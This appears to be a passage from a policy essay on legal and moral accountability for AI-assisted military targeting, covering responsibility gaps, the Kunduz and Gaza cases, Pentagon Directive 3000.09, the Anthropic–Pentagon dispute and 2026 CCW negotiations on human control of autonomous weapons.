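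Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close the remaining gap by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to test the software as he would train a soldier, monitor it, and step in when it went wrong. They would extend this duty to developers and procurement officers, who in their view also exercise a kind of command. Anyone who knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful attacks more likely would be liable as an accessory.

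This would put pressure on the people who choose and test the software. But Article 22 requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and treating software as a subordinate is an analogy. That limit may not apply, since command responsibility is arguably a form of liability and not part of a crime's definition. A developer also rarely has effective control over software once an army has it. A new law would be a safer way to impose these duties.

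One of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples shows that existing law is sometimes enough without the analogy. In late 2023 the Israeli military used an experimental AI tool that analysed phone calls to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. By their account, officers approved it despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The AI estimated where he was, but people knew about the buildings and decided that killing him justified destroying them, and a court could judge that decision without examining the software.

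A binding instruction from a machine may feel much like one from a commander, as Caspar and colleagues' results suggest, but an operator who follows it cannot claim the defence of superior orders. Article 33 covers only orders from "a Government or of a superior, whether military or civilian". An officer can, however, order his staff to act on a program's recommendations, as Israeli officers say happened with Lavender's lists. If such an order is unlawful, a soldier who carries it out has a defence only if he was legally bound to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not obviously unlawful. A court would probably find an order to bomb everyone on a list obviously unlawful if tests had shown the list to be mostly wrong, but it might not if the order cited a 90 per cent accuracy rate.

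A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and Article 25 does not affect that responsibility. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that the state is always responsible through the commander who authorises a weapon. For a future weapon that could change its own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state. A responsible state owes reparations, which may help victims' families more than a reprimand. But families can rarely sue a foreign army, and governments often prefer to make voluntary payments without admitting responsibility.

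### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that a weapon that learns and picks its own targets would leave nobody to hold responsible for its mistakes. Its programmers might have warned the army about its limits, and could not predict what it would learn later. Its commander did not choose the target. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

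The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, in which a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the institution behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to fly a plane they did not understand.

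With decision-support software, somebody has usually approved the attack, so the crumple zone is the more likely outcome. The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval had little influence over Lavender's lists, but his name might be the easiest to find. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses "cooked" for good soldiers whom an army has put in a position where they cannot decide well. Whoever put them there is partly responsible for their mistakes.

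In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that institutions create a responsibility gap, deliberately or through neglect, when they let leaders use a machine's output as "moral insulation". He denies that AI creates one by itself. His model for responsibility is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time. He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report. The ground commander at Kunduz ordered fire on an unverified Afghan report, and his superiors faulted him without needing a new theory of responsibility.

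Filler's reply justifies professional sanctions better than criminal punishment. A navy can dismiss a captain over something she did not know, because she accepted that risk with the post. Imprisoning her would require proof of a guilty mind, which is often missing. It was missing at Kunduz, even though people had made all the important decisions. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that human warfare already has an accountability gap but argues that nobody should treat it as inevitable. That seems the right response to Sparrow as well. The gap he describes is real, but it comes partly from how states have defined war crimes, and they could narrow it by punishing recklessness.

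### Whom observers blame

In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that when an autonomous weapon malfunctioned, respondents still blamed political and military leaders, and also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers.

A person who shares control with a machine may get more of the blame when both make mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of car crashes in which a person and a computer shared the driving. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one. When both did, participants blamed the person more. Elish's theory predicts this result, although drivers, unlike soldiers, have no commander.

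A study by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) included a chain of command. In the scenario, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to choose between striking a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of participants willing to judge the machines morally thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently for the same choice, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a military hierarchy whose approval could justify the decision.

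The participants in these experiments judged short stories, and none had a career or an institution to protect. A more direct test would give serving officers a case like Kunduz, vary only whether a person or a program picked the building, and ask what discipline they would recommend.

### Doubt and refusal

A soldier's feeling that the machine made the decision is not a legal defence. The Rome Statute excuses people for such things as mental illness, self-defence and threats of death, but not for a weak sense of agency. However, a soldier who feels this way may be slower to voice a doubt or to refuse an attack. He may also see nothing to report afterwards, so his commander may not learn of mistakes that need investigating.

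This is plausible, but Caspar and colleagues' experiments did not test it. Doubt can also fade when a crew satisfies itself that an attack is authorised and forgets that it still doesn't know what it is attacking. The crew at Kunduz had doubts and kept asking questions, but when they asked which rule allowed the strike, they learned who was taking responsibility for it and nothing more about the building.

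Soldiers can also hold their fire when the law would let them shoot. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. He did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked like "a fellow-creature" and not a Fascist. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons would follow the law better than people do. But they argue that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters without requiring it, while a machine programmed to obey that law would always use all the force it allows.

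Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's ability to change course for a reason nobody foresaw. An engineer could program a drone to spare anyone holding up his trousers, but that would only add another rule. They also admit that the freedom to change course lets people be cruel as well as merciful.

They see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software, because a person using the software can still decline to act on its output. In practice this freedom may be small. Orwell could spare the man because no one had ordered him to shoot that particular man, and no one was counting. A soldier is much less free to spare someone when a screen lists every lawful target and superiors can see each one he rejects.

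### Is it enough to obey the law?

According to Shany and Shereshevsky, some legal scholars, including Marco Sassòli and Eric Talbot Jensen, hold that an autonomous weapon may be lawful if it follows the rules of war at least as well as people do. The law of war is a practical compromise meant to reduce suffering after peace has failed. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than a person would, requiring a human to decide would mean more civilian deaths. Orwell's restraint saved an enemy soldier, but a family living next to a target might reasonably care more about accuracy than about restraint of that kind.

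Schwarz thinks people in this debate are asking the wrong question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she accepts that work on legal compliance is important, but objects that it treats responsibility as a technical requirement for a system to meet. For her, responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those they harm as human beings. She wants governments to ask whether their present course is likely to "propel us into a more violent future".

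The war in Gaza partly supports Schwarz's argument. Even if every strike had passed a legal review, the software would have let the bombing go on for longer, and lawyers who review strikes one at a time have no reason to object to how many there are. But no court can try a general for making the future more violent, and at Kunduz the existing rules would have protected the hospital if people had followed them. Schwarz's question is most useful before a government buys a system; once the system is in use, investigators can check whether people complied with the rules.

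### Records that show who decided

The Kunduz investigators could check the ground commander's account against video, radio recordings and tracking data. He said that he had believed an Afghan convoy was under fire about 600 metres from the target when he authorised the strike. The records showed that the convoy was about nine kilometres away, near the airfield, and in no danger. The investigators also established that a headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to the crew, but the message did not arrive and the headquarters never checked that it had.

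An inquiry into a strike based on software would need more than that:

| Question | Record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the operator see? | The screen as it was, including scores, warnings and the dates of images | Shows what the operator knew |
| What did they check? | The files they opened and for how long | Helps to separate an honest mistake from recklessness |
| Could they say no? | Tests of the reject button, and what followed earlier rejections | Shows whether they had control or only a title |
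| Who set the terms? | Signed changes to thresholds, training data and limits on civilian deaths | Points to commanders and developers |
| Who knew of errors? | Test results, complaints and dismissed alerts, with names and times | Shows what a commander should have known |

Scharf and Bazzy propose that investigators use "black box" data to trace how an AI reached its output. This could help explain why a program chose a building, but not what the officer believed about it, so an inquiry also needs a record of what was on the officer's screen. Filler warns against confusing such records with accountability. A log can show what happened, but someone must still judge the people involved and have the power to act on that judgement.

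Logs can create a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a person who had little control over the outcome. If the system records only the final click, the only name in the log will be that of the person who clicked. The people who lowered a threshold or cut the time for review need to sign for those decisions too.

The published Kunduz report redacts the names of most of those involved. Readers can follow what the ground commander and the crew did but can't match the findings to the punishments. An independent body with the full version could check whether the people who made the worst decisions received the heaviest penalties.

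## Rules on human control in the Pentagon and in Geneva

The Kunduz investigators could establish only afterwards what the gunship crew should have known, whereas rules on design, training and control are meant to apply before an attack. The United States has had such rules for its autonomous weapons since 2012, and in September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a list of what an international instrument might contain. Most of the evidence comes from official texts, machine-made transcripts of debates, news reports and arguments by interested parties. It shows what governments were willing to write down but very little about how crews behave under the rules.

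### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, to its own staff in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

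The Pentagon deliberately left the required level of human judgment open. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American delegation wrote that no fixed level suits every situation and that judgment need not mean controlling the weapon manually. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The commander who sends a loitering munition over farmland for an hour could therefore satisfy the Pentagon's directive, though she fails the standard set by the campaign group Article 36.

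Other requirements are more specific:

- Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Commanders and operators must learn what the system can and cannot do.
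- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

The senior review has large exceptions. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or defences that an operator supervises while they intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base or ship. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify for the second exception. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive itself does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Rules written for weapons hardly apply to Maven, because it does not fire anything.

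The directive binds the armed services, the regional commands and the rest of the Pentagon, but not the CIA or allied forces. It gives a victim's family no right to sue, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's consent.

The Pentagon was still using the directive's definitions in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, 2026). Two months later the command was still only a plan, and an internal memo set deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to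 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If the command puts many more drones into service, the directive's exceptions will matter more than they did in 2012.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without a human, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle.

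The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. A spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of military decisions. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include the use in which the spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest.

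The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

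Both sides have a reasonable point. An army can't plan around a supplier who might object in the middle of a war, and elected governments are more answerable than companies for how they fight. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses, and refusing to sell a product for a job it can't do is ordinary engineering caution. Neither court had to decide how much human judgment an attack requires. Anthropic's limit on weapons would have changed little for the officers using Maven against Iran, because they approved each target themselves.

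### From discussion to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which produced guiding principles in 2019 and a further report in 2023. The parties then told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, chaired this work and revised the draft, called the "rolling text", after each round.

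The group decides by consensus, so any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a sentence. It met for 30 days over three years. On the last evening the chair stopped the official clock at 4 September, and the group adopted its report early the next morning.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the adopted report, whether the rules cover a weapon depends on what it can do. The chair put the group's understanding on record on the final day, in a transcript published by the United Nations. Delegations had considered wording based on what a system was designed for or mainly does, but had not adopted it. A system also falls outside the definition if people have picked a "specific group of targets", such as one enemy formation. The rules do apply if people name only a class of target and the system decides which objects in that class to attack.

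Applied to the cases from Iraq, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, that would give roughly these results:

| System | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot with an automatic mode | Probably | It can select and engage tracks itself, whatever mode the crew choose |
| The drone in Zaporizhzhia | Yes, if the experts read the wreckage correctly | Its software selected an object from a class |
| A drone locked on to a lorry chosen by its pilot | No | A person selected the target |
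| Lavender and Maven | No | People ordered each attack |

### Control, training and automation bias

Under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), states were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. The adopted wording is "control and human judgment", so "human" now modifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to apply "human" to both nouns.

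The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate over this change. Israel welcomed the new order because the old one could suggest that a person must keep control throughout an operation. The United Kingdom argued that controls exercised by humans are only part of what keeps an attack lawful, since armies also build limits into the weapon. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

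Delegates also discussed whether people should still be able to act on their judgment while a weapon is operating. Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This time limit applies to missile attacks but not to the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

The Red Cross took a middle position. Its representative said that the law of war does not always require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The draft listed ways to do this, including limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. It set no maximum for any of them and no longer mentioned the number of attacks. The Red Cross wanted that reference restored and treated the list as a minimum, whereas Canada said that the measures were neither existing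 nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

The December draft called for "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and everyone responsible for them in the chain of command. In January 2026 some participants in expert talks had asked for new training whenever an AI system changes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Their request makes sense because a software update can suddenly introduce new weaknesses into a system the operator knows well. However, "appropriate" sets no minimum length or content for training, so the Army could have applied the word to the rote drills it gave Patriot crews before they shot down the Tornado.

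The September debate on testing was about similar qualifiers. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted simulations to be "realistic", while the United Kingdom wanted them only "when necessary". The chair also weakened the duty to make sure that people understand the weapon. He presented his revised draft in a session that the United Nations also transcribed. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A weapon might meet that wording if an engineer understands its program, even if the officer at the screen does not.

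Under the December draft, states were to take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", the tendency to trust machines too much. Ukraine wanted the bias clauses in the September version to use "must", because it considered such measures part of the precautions the law already requires. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. But none of the wording specifies what the measures should be. A state could give its officers brief training on automation bias and then order them to approve a target list without looking at the evidence.

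Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what negotiators removed from the text in the final bargaining, partly at the insistence of the United States and Russia. They cut references to ethics, to design and development, and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. The text is now based only on the law of war instead of on international law generally. The list of removals does not include training or automation bias.

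The loss of traceability matters for later inquiries because, as the British delegate explained, engineers use the term for the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 required AI weapons to follow Pentagon principles that include traceability and reliability. On these points, the United States had stricter rules for its own weapons than the Geneva text it helped to weaken.

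Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards". It also read the text as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a human has already approved. Other states may read the text differently, but on Turkey's reading a government needs to change little to accept it.

### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. According to the legal news site Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

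The United States favours voluntary norms. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued in 2025 that "human control" is a new term that the law of war does not require and that states interpret differently. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

Russia accepts the phrase "human control". According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that states should choose its forms and methods. A government with this view could say that an operator controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone by programming its destination.

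European governments disagreed over how hard to press for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for one, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing. The United Kingdom gave more weight to preserving consensus. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

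*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, so the rise may overstate how many governments changed their minds. The 70 were already a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but they can't open negotiations without consensus.

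The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. Its working paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026) had proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a bridge or a lorry becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, which may change before the weapon arrives. This rule would have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without requiring its software to determine who was using the fuel. It would also rule out some lawful attacks, such as one on an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition.

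### Votes and a spoken understanding

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a text there. In November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five. The Assembly later adopted it as *A/RES/80/57*. The resolution urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The committee voted on the subject again in October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference. Such votes put pressure on governments but do not oblige them to negotiate.

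The same month as the conference, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account called in general terms for keeping AI "always under human control", but did not include the military commitment Bessent described.

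"Involved" is also a low standard, because it covers the Israeli officer who checked only whether a voice was male. In November 2024 the United States and China reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It at least appeared in writing and specified the decision it covered.

### What the rules leave out

Much of what soldiers and investigators have described falls outside both sets of rules. The Geneva entries in this table refer to the subjects of the September text, and "indirectly" means that no clause deals with the problem but a general duty might help.

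| Soldier's concern | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target lists and scores from software | Mostly outside, if the software is not part of a weapon | Outside |
| Number of targets per reviewer | No limit | No limit |
| Time to decide | No minimum | No minimum |
| Rejecting the machine's output | The operator must be able to switch the weapon off | Indirectly, through human judgment |
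| Mental health | Not covered | Not covered |

Both texts limit how long a weapon may operate, but neither sets a minimum time for a person to think. An army could therefore give one analyst 1,000 names a day to review and still comply with every clause on autonomous weapons, because the analyst's approval keeps the software outside the definition of such a weapon.

Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that governance has failed on human oversight of AI targeting. They write that this oversight meets the requirement for a person in the loop on paper, but incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it. The daily target counts in Gaza support their point about incentives.

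The ordinary law of war allows a soldier to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but most doubts about a machine's output are less certain than that. A button for rejecting targets is not enough, because an officer who thinks a score looks wrong must also be able to use it without proving a crime or damaging her career. Neither text protects her if she does, or requires anyone to record what happened to officers who rejected targets before her.

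Workload would be easier to regulate than judgment. Air forces already limit how long pilots may fly and require them to rest, because tired pilots are more likely to crash. An army could set similar limits for the people who review targets, and count how many names each person reviews per shift. Such a rule would be easy to audit, though it would not by itself give reviewers more evidence to check.

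### Is existing law enough?

The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate weapons and excessive civilian harm, whether a person or a program picks the target. The United States and Russia rely on this existing law in their arguments against a new standard of control. The United States argues that such a standard would add disputes about its meaning and might restrict useful weapons without preventing any unlawful attack. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone's software will wait for a pilot or select a target without one.

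The attacks in Minab and Kunduz also support this side. People approved both, and existing law already required them to take precautions, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have added little.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and the way Russia and Turkey interpret control suggests that this concern was justified. A binding rule would also survive a change of defence secretary, which Directive 3000.09 might not. There is a precedent for acting early, since the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

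But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that few armies thought they needed, while jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to want autonomous drones. States could negotiate in another forum that doesn't require consensus, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

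The case for binding rules is stronger when the rules are specific. "Control and human judgment" would mean little more in a protocol than in a voluntary text, because each state would still decide what satisfies it. A ban on autonomous attacks against people, or a limit to targets that are military by nature, would give a lawyer a definite test to apply before launch. Neither rule would help an analyst who has 20 seconds to approve a name suggested by a decision-support system. States would have to extend the talks to cover such systems, but the expert group's subject for 2027 and 2028 is still autonomous weapons.
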